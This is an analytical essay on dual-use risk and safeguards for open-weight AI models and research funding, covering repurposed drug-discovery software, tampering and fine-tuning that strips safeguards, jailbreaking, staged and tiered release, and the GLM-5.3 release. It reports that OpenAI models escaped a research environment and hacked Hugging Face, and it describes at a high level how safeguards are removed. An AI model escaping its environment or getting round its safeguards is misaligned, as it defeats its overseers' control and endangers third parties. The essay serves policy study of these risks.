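# Safeguards against dual use in open AI tools and research funding

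## Dual use, open release and where a safeguard can sit

A tool or finding is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Arms-control officials still use it mainly for goods with both civilian and military uses. In discussions of research, the term has widened to cover work that has a good primary purpose but could also be used in harmful ways its makers did not intend.

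The problem matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers publish many of their models, datasets, code libraries and software agents so that others can check their results and build on them. Someone who means harm can download the same files, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A safeguard against misuse therefore has to work before publication or keep working once the files are public. People have proposed putting safeguards in the tools themselves, in the research community's habits, and in the conditions of research funding.

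### A drug-discovery model turned towards harm

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses AI to look for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control invited it to speak about how such software could do harm. In a 2022 paper, the company's researchers and their co-authors wrote, "The thought had never previously struck us" (summarised in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022). To prepare the talk, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, set the software to look for toxic compounds, which it normally penalised. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

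Nobody made any of the molecules on the list. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and they decided not to narrow the list or test anything on it.

How much the test proves is debatable. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, says it showed how easily someone can redirect such a tool, but that the toxicity of the particular molecules remains a prediction. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that theoretical possibilities had repeatedly failed in practice in past weapons programmes, and that regulation could be premature. The conference's own organisers were also measured. In *Assessing emerging technologies from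 an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) called the case a wake-up call, but added that an attacker would find established weapons easier than untried ones.

That last objection concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. It is a good reason to doubt that this one program brought a chemical attack much closer. It does not change the more general finding that the helpful tool and the harmful one were almost the same software. Ekins and Urbina could turn one into the other because they had the model and its code, which an open release gives to everyone.

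### What a developer releases

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train a model by running it on examples, called training data, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field. The weights contain whatever the model has learned, so a person with a copy of them has the result of that training without having paid for it.

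Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It is an ordinary and useful practice, used, for example, to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) surveyed 1,196 models and found that about one in five were fine-tuned versions of an existing model.

The same procedure can undo a safeguard. Tampering with a model means changing its weights or internal workings so that its safeguards weaken or a removed ability returns. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get round a safeguard without changing the model. Closed and open models are both vulnerable to jailbreaking, but open models are also vulnerable to tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo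 any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this difficult. Tamper resistance is measured by how much computing power, data and skill tampering takes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that fine-tuning on common, innocuous data can weaken safeguards by accident.

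An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The non-profit Open Source Initiative's definition requires the developer to publish the code and describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Most open-weight models don't meet the first requirement, because their developers withhold the data or the training code. A developer who adds a safeguard through a behavioural-use licence, which permits copying and modification but forbids listed uses, doesn't meet the second, however much else they publish.

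Whether people can download a model's weights matters more for misuse than whether the model is labelled open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access levels, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chatbots and programming interfaces (APIs, through which other software sends requests to a model), to downloadable weights and finally to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Until the weights are released, the developer runs the model and can monitor its use, refuse some requests and fix faults. After that, each user runs a private copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which hinders casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already saved. Tse and colleagues therefore call open-weight release "one-directional", since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the decision.

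### Four places for a safeguard

Developers can build safeguards into the model itself, during training or shortly after it. One method is to filter the training data, removing material on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. Another is to train the finished model to refuse certain requests. These safeguards are part of the weights, so they operate wherever anyone runs the model, which makes them unusually attractive for open release. However, anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards by tampering, and the effort this takes varies a good deal by safeguard method.

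**Safeguards around the model** act at the moment of download or use. The company that runs a service can filter requests and answers and check users' identities, the developer can set licence terms, and the hosting site can set its own rules. On a hosted service, only the operator can switch a filter off. With an open-weight model the user is the operator, and Casper and colleagues describe disabling an external filter as trivial. A licence stays in force after download, but a user can ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions reports that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes despite an express prohibition. Controlled access can also protect data. Epoch AI blacked out the information about safeguards in its published survey of biology models and asks researchers who want it to apply.

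A safeguard can sit in **the research community's customs**, which conference organisers, journals, reviewers, employers and colleagues impose. These customs act mostly before publication, and earlier still where researchers have learned to ask what harm their work could do. Any researcher willing to put up with disapproval can ignore them, or post the work online without review. The customs do not constrain a stranger who downloads the result.

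**In funding.** A public agency, foundation or company can attach conditions to its money, or pay for safety work that a laboratory could not otherwise afford. This is the earliest of the four points because it comes before the tool exists. The funder can waive its conditions, and an applicant can look for money elsewhere, but a later user cannot undo a decision not to build the tool.

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" makes recommendations for the last three of these places, but none that involve changing the model itself. It recommends providing public access through an API, with code and data available on request. It also calls for discussion at scientific conferences, better ethical training for students, and statements of broader impact in applications to funding bodies.

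### What "cultural safeguard" means

The phrase "cultural safeguard" has no settled meaning. Writers on AI also use "cultural" to describe whether a model respects the norms of different societies, which is the subject of *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025). For dual use, a cultural safeguard is a shared norm against misuse, together with the documents and procedures that put it into practice, such as checklists, licences and reviews. A licence sets legal terms for using a model, but it also works as a custom when users follow it even though they don't fear a lawsuit.

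That same paper reproduces a good example, a conference checklist on which authors must state whether they have described safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. According to the guidance beside the question, effective safeguards are hard to provide, but authors should make a good-faith effort. The paper's answer was "not applicable", which under the guidance is only for papers that pose no such risk.

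Other fields have gone further. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, observed in a white paper on responsible publication that biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers already have norms for releasing high-risk work. Righetti and Boulanin add that the preprint servers for biology and medicine screen submissions for biosecurity risks, but the server where roboticists post their papers has no such screening. They also argue that formal measures work only in organisations whose culture supports them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that responsible practice in the AI community was progressing "but inconsistently", and described it as a collective action problem that needs governments to step in. A laboratory that withholds its work is at a disadvantage when its competitors publish theirs.

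### One protein model from grant to download

Suppose a university laboratory wants to build a model that designs proteins for medicines. The ability to design a protein that attaches firmly to a chosen target is valuable for treating disease, but someone could also misuse it to help make a disease worse.

The laboratory applies for a grant. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that funders and universities review such a project before work begins if the applicants can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability, or if they plan to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. Hanke and colleagues think this is feasible in biology because most biological models have a specific purpose that their developers know from the start, whereas nobody plans the dangerous abilities of a general-purpose chatbot. In the imagined case, the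 proposed dataset includes proteins from dangerous viruses, so the review goes ahead. The funder asks the laboratory to leave that material out and to budget for safety tests. It also gets the laboratory to promise that only approved users will have access if the tests reveal a dangerous ability. An obvious weakness, which Hanke and colleagues acknowledge, is that the lead researcher has to flag the project and stands to lose time and perhaps money by doing so.

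Next the team assembles its data and filters it. Filtering is easier now than later, because after training the only clean remedy is to train the model again. The resulting model is weaker on viruses but about as good at everything else as one trained on unfiltered data. Roughly the same thing happened with two real models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, when their developers left out viral sequences. The team then runs its tests and writes a paper. A conference checklist prompts the team to describe its safeguards, and a reviewer who still has concerns can raise an ethics flag, which formally marks a submission as ethically concerning. The team could also skip peer review, as Hanke and colleagues point out that many biology models appear without it.

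The laboratory then chooses how to release the model. If it keeps the model on its own server, it can check who the users are, block requests that involve dangerous proteins and watch for odd patterns of use. If it publishes the weights, it can attach a licence and choose a host with rules against harmful versions, but it can no longer check users or block requests once someone has downloaded the file. The remaining technical safeguard is the gap in what the model learned, which the funder's review helped to shape months earlier. A determined person can try to fill that gap.

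Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the biology models in its survey, or 1.4% excluding the leading general-purpose language models. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. These figures probably overstate the neglect because, as Hanke and colleagues stress, most biology models pose no substantial risk. But universities build the great majority of biology models, often with little money for safety work, and Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirement to do any.

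Informed people hold three views on whether the laboratory should publish the weights at all. Some think openness itself protects, because outsiders can examine an open model, defenders can adapt it, and control does not rest with a few companies. Others, including Özcan and colleagues, want developers to release models with safeguards and in stages, opening each one only as far as the evidence of safety allows. Still others think some models should not be released openly in any form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this view by warning that certain models might enable acute misuse even with safeguards in place. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether knowledge left out of a model's training stays out, and whether training can make a model resist modification. People also disagree about whether filters, licences and hosting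 rules restrain the people they are meant for, whether checklists and reviews change what researchers build, and how much a funder can achieve before the work starts. The most important questions are how much harm open release adds to what is already possible and how much good research restriction would prevent. Even if all of these were settled, people could still disagree about how large a risk of a rare disaster to accept in return for daily benefits.

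## The view that openness itself protects

Some organisations and researchers that build or study open models regard publication as itself a safety measure. They include Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser; the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory; the hosting company Hugging Face; and many academics. In October 2023 Mozilla and Columbia University organised an open letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety, and more than 1,800 people signed it.

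Large companies took up this view in July 2026, when Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) put the number of signatories at 32 on the first day, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or models and would profit from a large open market, so their number is weak evidence for the letter's arguments.

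### What outsiders can check

A company that keeps its model on its own servers decides what outsiders can learn about it. Outsiders can send requests and read the answers, but they can't see the weights or the training data, and often they can't see the model's confidence scores for its answers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the small example that some standard measures of a model's accuracy can't be calculated without those scores. The company can also change or withdraw the model without notice, and then nobody can repeat an earlier experiment.

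Researchers who have the weights can do much more. They can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour and, as Tse and colleagues point out, simulate attacks with the same public tools that a real attacker would use. They can also study what the model's internal parts do. This work, called interpretability research, mostly depends on access to the weights. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, add that researchers have searched open training datasets for toxic material and used open models to study how fine-tuning strengthens or removes safeguards. Much of what is known about the weakness of safeguards therefore comes from open models.

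Ai2 wants developers to publish more than their models' weights. When outside researchers find a way round a closed model's safeguards, they usually tell the company, which fixes that one behaviour and seldom explains how. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) compares such fixes to "band-aids". Ai2 publishes its own OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate versions, so that researchers can trace harmful behaviour to its source. It also publishes WildTeaming, a program that collects the tricks real users have devised against safeguards. WildTeaming found up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems, and Ai2 used it to build a public set of 262,000 safety-training examples. Any developer can now train models to resist the attacks in the collection, although attackers could also learn from it.

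Few releases are as complete as OLMo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can study what such a model does, but finding out why is much harder. Many also lack the equipment. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who use open models, relays the objection that even "maximally open" releases require computing power on the scale of a data centre. The scrutiny argument is correct but limited, because publishing weights makes scrutiny possible without ensuring that anyone does it.

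### Help for defenders

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable model (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI reported that they had escaped from a research environment while looking for the solution to a cybersecurity test.

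Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to investigate the attack, but the safeguards on the leading American models got in the way, so they ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026). The cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, quoted by the Washington think tank CEPA, says that the first steps of attacking a network and of defending it look exactly the same. A safeguard that filters requests by their content will therefore tend to block both.

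Companies can give trusted defenders special access to closed models, but an open model is available to anyone who needs it. ORF Middle East, a research institute, says that American companies have approved only a few hundred organisations for their most capable cybersecurity models, and that nobody drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next.

The incident is good evidence that a refusal can hurt a defender at a bad moment. It is much weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers, since GLM-5.2 would have been equally available to an intruder. Delangue answers that attackers already use AI agents without guardrails, but that is a claim about marginal risk that a single incident can't settle.

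### Who holds the power

If a few companies run all the capable models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purpose. A fault or break-in at one company also affects everyone who depends on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports keeping some models closed, but it accepts that open weights distribute power and reduce such single points of failure. It also warns that keeping certain models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

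The benefit of openness is clearest where companies have little reason to serve people. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

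It is less clear whether openness spreads power over the technology as a whole. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, argue that a large company can publish a model and still control the computing power, the software tools and even the accepted meaning of "open". The company also chooses the values it trains into the model. Eiras and colleagues, who favour open release, concede that open models are "currently undemocratic" for similar reasons. Usage figures also suggest that power remains concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Open release has reduced the dominance of the leading American companies, partly by making many users reliant on a handful of Chinese ones. This dependence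 is milder, though, because users can keep a model they have downloaded whatever its developer does next.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. In their paper recording the meeting, François and colleagues mainly argue that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. The system includes the filters and monitoring around the model, the instructions it runs under, its users and their purposes.

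For example, a speech-to-text tool that occasionally invents a sentence is a nuisance in an office, but in hospitals such tools have put imaginary treatments into patients' records. A test of the model alone would miss this difference, because the model could be identical in both places. The problem is harder with AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that is allowed to view balances, save payment templates and schedule payments. Each permission looks harmless, but together they would let the agent move a large sum in instalments too small to set off an alarm, so someone has to watch the whole sequence of actions.

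If safety depends on the system, the many organisations that build products on open models need good safety tools, but participants in the Convening found gaps in what was available. They could not find an open benchmark for testing whether a model is safe for children. The available tools for detecting images of child abuse compare files with databases of known images, so they miss newly generated ones. Most of the roughly twenty content filters they compared handled only text, and most worked only in English. Filters can also be biased in ways that are hard to notice. Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

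The Convening called for shared, open tools to fill these gaps. Developers wanted filters that cover speech and video, give reasons for blocking content and have adjustable thresholds, along with a practical "cookbook" for choosing among filters. Other priorities were safeguards designed for agents, a broader definition of harm, and a way for the communities that AI affects to help write and test the rules. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, which builds free safety tools, including some for detecting and reporting child abuse. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes a later effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia, one of the alliance's founders, is providing a framework for testing and auditing agents.

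The Convening mainly considered accidents and misuse by people with little skill. François and colleagues say they left out determined, experienced attackers and most safeguards that developers apply before or during training. Within those limits the system view is persuasive, since careless deployment causes many of today's harms. It offers much less protection against deliberate misuse of an open-weight model, because the person misusing it can leave out the filters.

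### Safeguards as tools of censorship

A safeguard that works as intended can still be dangerous if the wrong people use it. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that alignment methods are themselves dual use. Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values, but the methods don't determine whose. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

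Since every safeguard suppresses something, Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They worry mainly about governments and the companies that train large models. They then search three families of methods for evidence that someone has already used each for political control.

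**Data filtering** removes unwanted text before training, using lists of banned words and websites or a second model trained to recognise such text. Only an organisation that can train a model from scratch can use this method, but it affects the model deeply. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times reporting that Chinese companies filter out politically "problematic" material and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". They also cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in simplified Chinese, probably because Chinese censorship had already shaped the text available for training. This shows how strongly missing data can affect a model, but it isn't really a case of a safeguard being misused, since the Western developers hadn't set out to censor anything.

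The next stage is preference training. In its most common form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In other versions, written principles replace some or all of the human judgements. Whoever picks the judges or writes the principles can steer the result. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because refusal training is also a standard way to stop a model from helping criminals.

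**Run-time controls** act while the model is in use. They include hidden instructions placed before the user's message (a system prompt) and filters that check requests and answers. They require few resources and are quick to change, but they are shallow. Ball and Hackemann give an American example and a Chinese one. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from the Grok chatbot that he disagreed with, and its tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the system prompt. Some of the changes led Grok to praise Hitler. In China, journalists watched the model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

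Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, citing suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, the help that unprotected models could give criminals and terrorists, and the growing danger of mistakes as AI systems act more independently. They ask for disclosure of how companies align their models, better tests for suppressed information, competition among many models, and more honest reflection by researchers on how others could misuse their work. They also raise the objection that they exaggerate the risk, since a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done. The objection has some force, because the evidence shows that governments and companies use these methods for political ends, but not how much less censorship there would be if the methods were worse.

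The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and its chatbot avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann note that further training can remove behaviour instilled by preference training. A user who has the weights can therefore undo the censorship, but a malicious user can remove a safeguard against weapons advice in the same way. If researchers learned to make safeguards that resist tampering, a censor could use the same methods to make political refusals hard to remove.

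### Copies that nobody can patch

Scrutiny protects people only if someone can act on the findings. Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular open-weight model gives dangerous help under certain conditions. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one. Eiras and colleagues count this as one of the few clear drawbacks of openness. They admit that well-meaning users may never hear about the correction and that malicious ones will ignore it.

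The comparison with open-source software that opens the July 2026 letter is weakest here. Someone who runs a web server has a good reason to repair a flaw in it because the flaw endangers them. But a flaw that lets a model assist an attack mostly endangers other people, and the attacker has a good reason to keep it.

People who hold this view reply, first, that closed models are not fully under control either. Users can jailbreak them, and some customers run copies on their own premises. One early customer leaked a large model belonging to the French company Mistral. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the July letter's warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". All this is true, and it shows that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. But publishing a model's weights always makes them impossible to recall, while leaks happen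 only occasionally.

Eiras and colleagues also expect old models to lose their appeal to attackers as better closed models with closer monitoring appear. This seems doubtful, because an attacker has little reason to move to a monitored service, and Mozilla now puts the gap between the best open and closed models at only about four months. The letter's reply is stronger. It accepts that nobody can control released weights but argues that defenders with comparable models can find and repair weaknesses in the systems attackers target. That could work well for software, which its owners can patch, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, where no one can distribute a repair so quickly.

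Finally, Eiras and colleagues urge developers and hosting sites to adopt rigorous policies on release and access. This advice is sensible, but it contradicts part of the original claim. If developers must take special care before releasing weights because they can't correct mistakes afterwards, then openness does not protect by itself, and much of the protection depends on that care.

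## The view that open tools should be released with safeguards, in stages

Some researchers and companies would require evidence of safety before each step towards openness. Few of them are hostile to open models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that one serious misuse could turn the public against open release and end it altogether, which gives supporters of openness their own reason to want safeguards.

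### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but it published only the smallest of four versions. The company feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published bigger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

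The staged release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI nine months to watch how people used the weaker versions. But OpenAI could not control the outcome, because two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model in August, before OpenAI had finished its release. GPT-2 was also weak by later standards, so we can learn little from it about how staging would work for a model that could do serious harm.

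OpenAI took a different approach in 2025 with gpt-oss, its next open-weight language model. According to Petropoulos and his co-authors, the company delayed the release in July for extra safety tests. Its staff fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that even then it was no more dangerous than models already available. OpenAI then released the weights, and other people soon posted hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed.

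This was a better test than the one in 2019, since it measured what the model could do for someone who misused it instead of waiting to see whether anyone did. OpenAI had tried to allow for the stripped versions. But nobody outside the company had any power over the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

### Opening a model by tiers

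The same three researchers, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, set out a system of tiers in July 2025. One of their examples shows why they wanted it. Anthropic had restricted its closed model Opus 4 on safety grounds, warning that it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

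Under their proposal, most models would stay fully open. They note that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and that it makes no sense to judge them all by one standard. Stricter conditions would apply to advanced models that exceed a defined safety threshold but would clearly benefit science. Developers would let only credentialed researchers download these models and would require them to meet security standards to guard against leaks. UK Biobank similarly checks the scientists who ask for its medical and genetic data. A wider group could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where people can use a model without getting a copy of its weights. If a developer could not make any of these arrangements safe, it would not release the model.

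The tiers differ in how easily a developer can withdraw access, which for a sandbox takes only hours. A download limited to verified researchers is closer to publication, because one careless or dishonest researcher can leak the file, and then it spreads like any other open model. Vetting makes a leak less likely, but the developer still can't recall a file once it has leaked.

Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes do most of the work of setting the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. They point to the "safety case", a method promoted by the UK's institute, in which a developer states a precise claim about a model's safety and supports it with evidence and argument.

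Two reports on AI and biological weapons show why agreement on the evidence will be hard to reach. Both the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that AI systems could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and saw less urgency, while RAND focused on general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. Regulators who read only one of the reports would probably set different limits depending on which one they read.

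Tiered access also costs money, because somebody has to check applicants, run the sandboxes and watch for abuse. Özcan and colleagues think that developers who believe in openness should be ready to pay for this, and that public and philanthropic funders should support research on better safeguards.

### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues published a much more detailed procedure in November 2026. Z.AI, one of the leading publishers of open-weight models, wrote it jointly with Concordia AI. The framework is more interesting than another think-tank proposal because a company with a commercial interest in open release has endorsed reasons for sometimes holding back. Z.AI has also helped write the standard by which people will judge its own releases.

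The framework covers only general-purpose open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the best available. It addresses misuse and accidents but not loss of human control over an AI system, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that danger worse. They take two kinds of boundary from an earlier framework for all advanced models. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. They then use four dimensions to assess how close a given open model comes to these lines.

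The deployment environment is the setting in which a model runs, including the rules and oversight there. An open-weight model may run in a hospital, in a bank or on a private computer in any country, and its developer won't know where.

A threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users relying on ready-made tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the model developer's. They stress that these groups help one another. Once a capable team has stripped a model's safeguards and reposted it, an ordinary user can download the result without special skill. It would therefore be a mistake to judge a release by the typical user's abilities.

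Enabling capability is what a model can do that makes a particular harm possible. The most important abilities are bottlenecks, without which the plan would fail. Developers can reasonably test a closed model with its filters on, as customers will use it. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could make the model do by fine-tuning it, because someone may eventually try.

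The last dimension, societal resilience, is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. It improves, for instance, when DNA synthesis companies screen their orders or when network defenders have good tools. Open release can itself raise resilience by giving defenders a model they can adapt.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together outweigh the fourth. Tse and colleagues offer no formula for this and recommend an overall judgement, but they say the threshold should be lower for open weights. For example, a company might reasonably offer a hosted model that is fairly good at finding flaws in hospital computer systems, because staff could notice a customer who was scanning hospitals and close the account. If the company published the weights, nobody could cut off that user, and a wider range of people could modify the model before using it. The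 model's ability would be the same but the expected harm would be greater, so a score that is acceptable for the hosted service may be too high for open weights.

Tse and colleagues say that the same model can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the resilience of the society that receives it. But published weights reach every society at once, including those with weak hospitals and badly maintained networks, and the framework leaves this problem open. A cautious developer would have to set the threshold for the least prepared society, and then few advanced models might pass.

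Before training a model, the developer estimates how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards, a gap that tends to widen as models get larger. Before release, the developer simulates tampering, gives auditors full access to the weights and compares the model with existing tools to find its marginal risk. More capable models need more testing, ranging from light checks for a model well below the best closed ones to the most intensive tests and an outside audit for one that surpasses them. If the developer later changes the training data, the tools the model can use or the way it is released, the developer has to rerun the affected tests.

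The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and baseline safety practices, and follows up reports of its effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting sites take further measures | Releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offers it through an API while evaluating the weights |
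| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after publication, Tse and colleagues say the response must come from the wider ecosystem.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. But when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

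The reason was GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Z.AI had made the model from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by further training alone, which included practice at finding software flaws. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, this ability "developed faster than we expected". On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in software, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, slightly above the best American models. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on the same test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Z.AI meant to train the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew beyond what the company intended. A review before the project began might have missed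 this, which is a good reason to test again at the end.

Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, in controlled settings. It planned to widen this group gradually and to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. It also described several layers of protection, including filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. By 18 August customers could use the model through an API, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis on an Italian website. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

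Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is not a neutral source, because Concordia AI later published the framework with Z.AI, but the change from June is real. Tse and colleagues now cite the release as an example of how to choose between channels. Their only source is Z.AI's post of 14 August, which described the plan before the company had completed it.

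It is hard to tell what the two weeks of testing covered. Z.AI described the evaluation as comprehensive in a statement carried by IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. But the model card gives only capability scores, with no figures for how often the model refused malicious tasks or how much tampering its safeguards withstood.

Those figures would have been useful because the earlier model, GLM-5.2, had done badly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. GLM-5.3 may well be better, but its filters and monitoring are part of Z.AI's own service and don't come with the download.

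More is known about the search for flaws in other people's software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.AI, Tsinghua and Nankai universities, and several Chinese security companies together found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) credits the finds to Z.AI's GLM models in general, so versions before GLM-5.3 may have contributed. Either way, the work gave defenders practical help before Z.AI released the weights.

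Most of the repairs may not have come in time. On 18 August the public register listed 53 of the flaws as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, meaning the finders were keeping the details private, normally so that maintainers could fix them. Ten days later anyone could download a model that was good at finding such flaws. Some embargoed flaws may already have had fixes, so the figure doesn't show how many were still dangerous. But two weeks is not long for the maintainers of 269 projects to write repairs, test them and get users to install them.

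The licence adds little protection. It allows people to run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, fine-tune it and use it commercially. It requires a safety review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This rule covers the largest cloud companies, which are among the least likely to use the model for a break-in.

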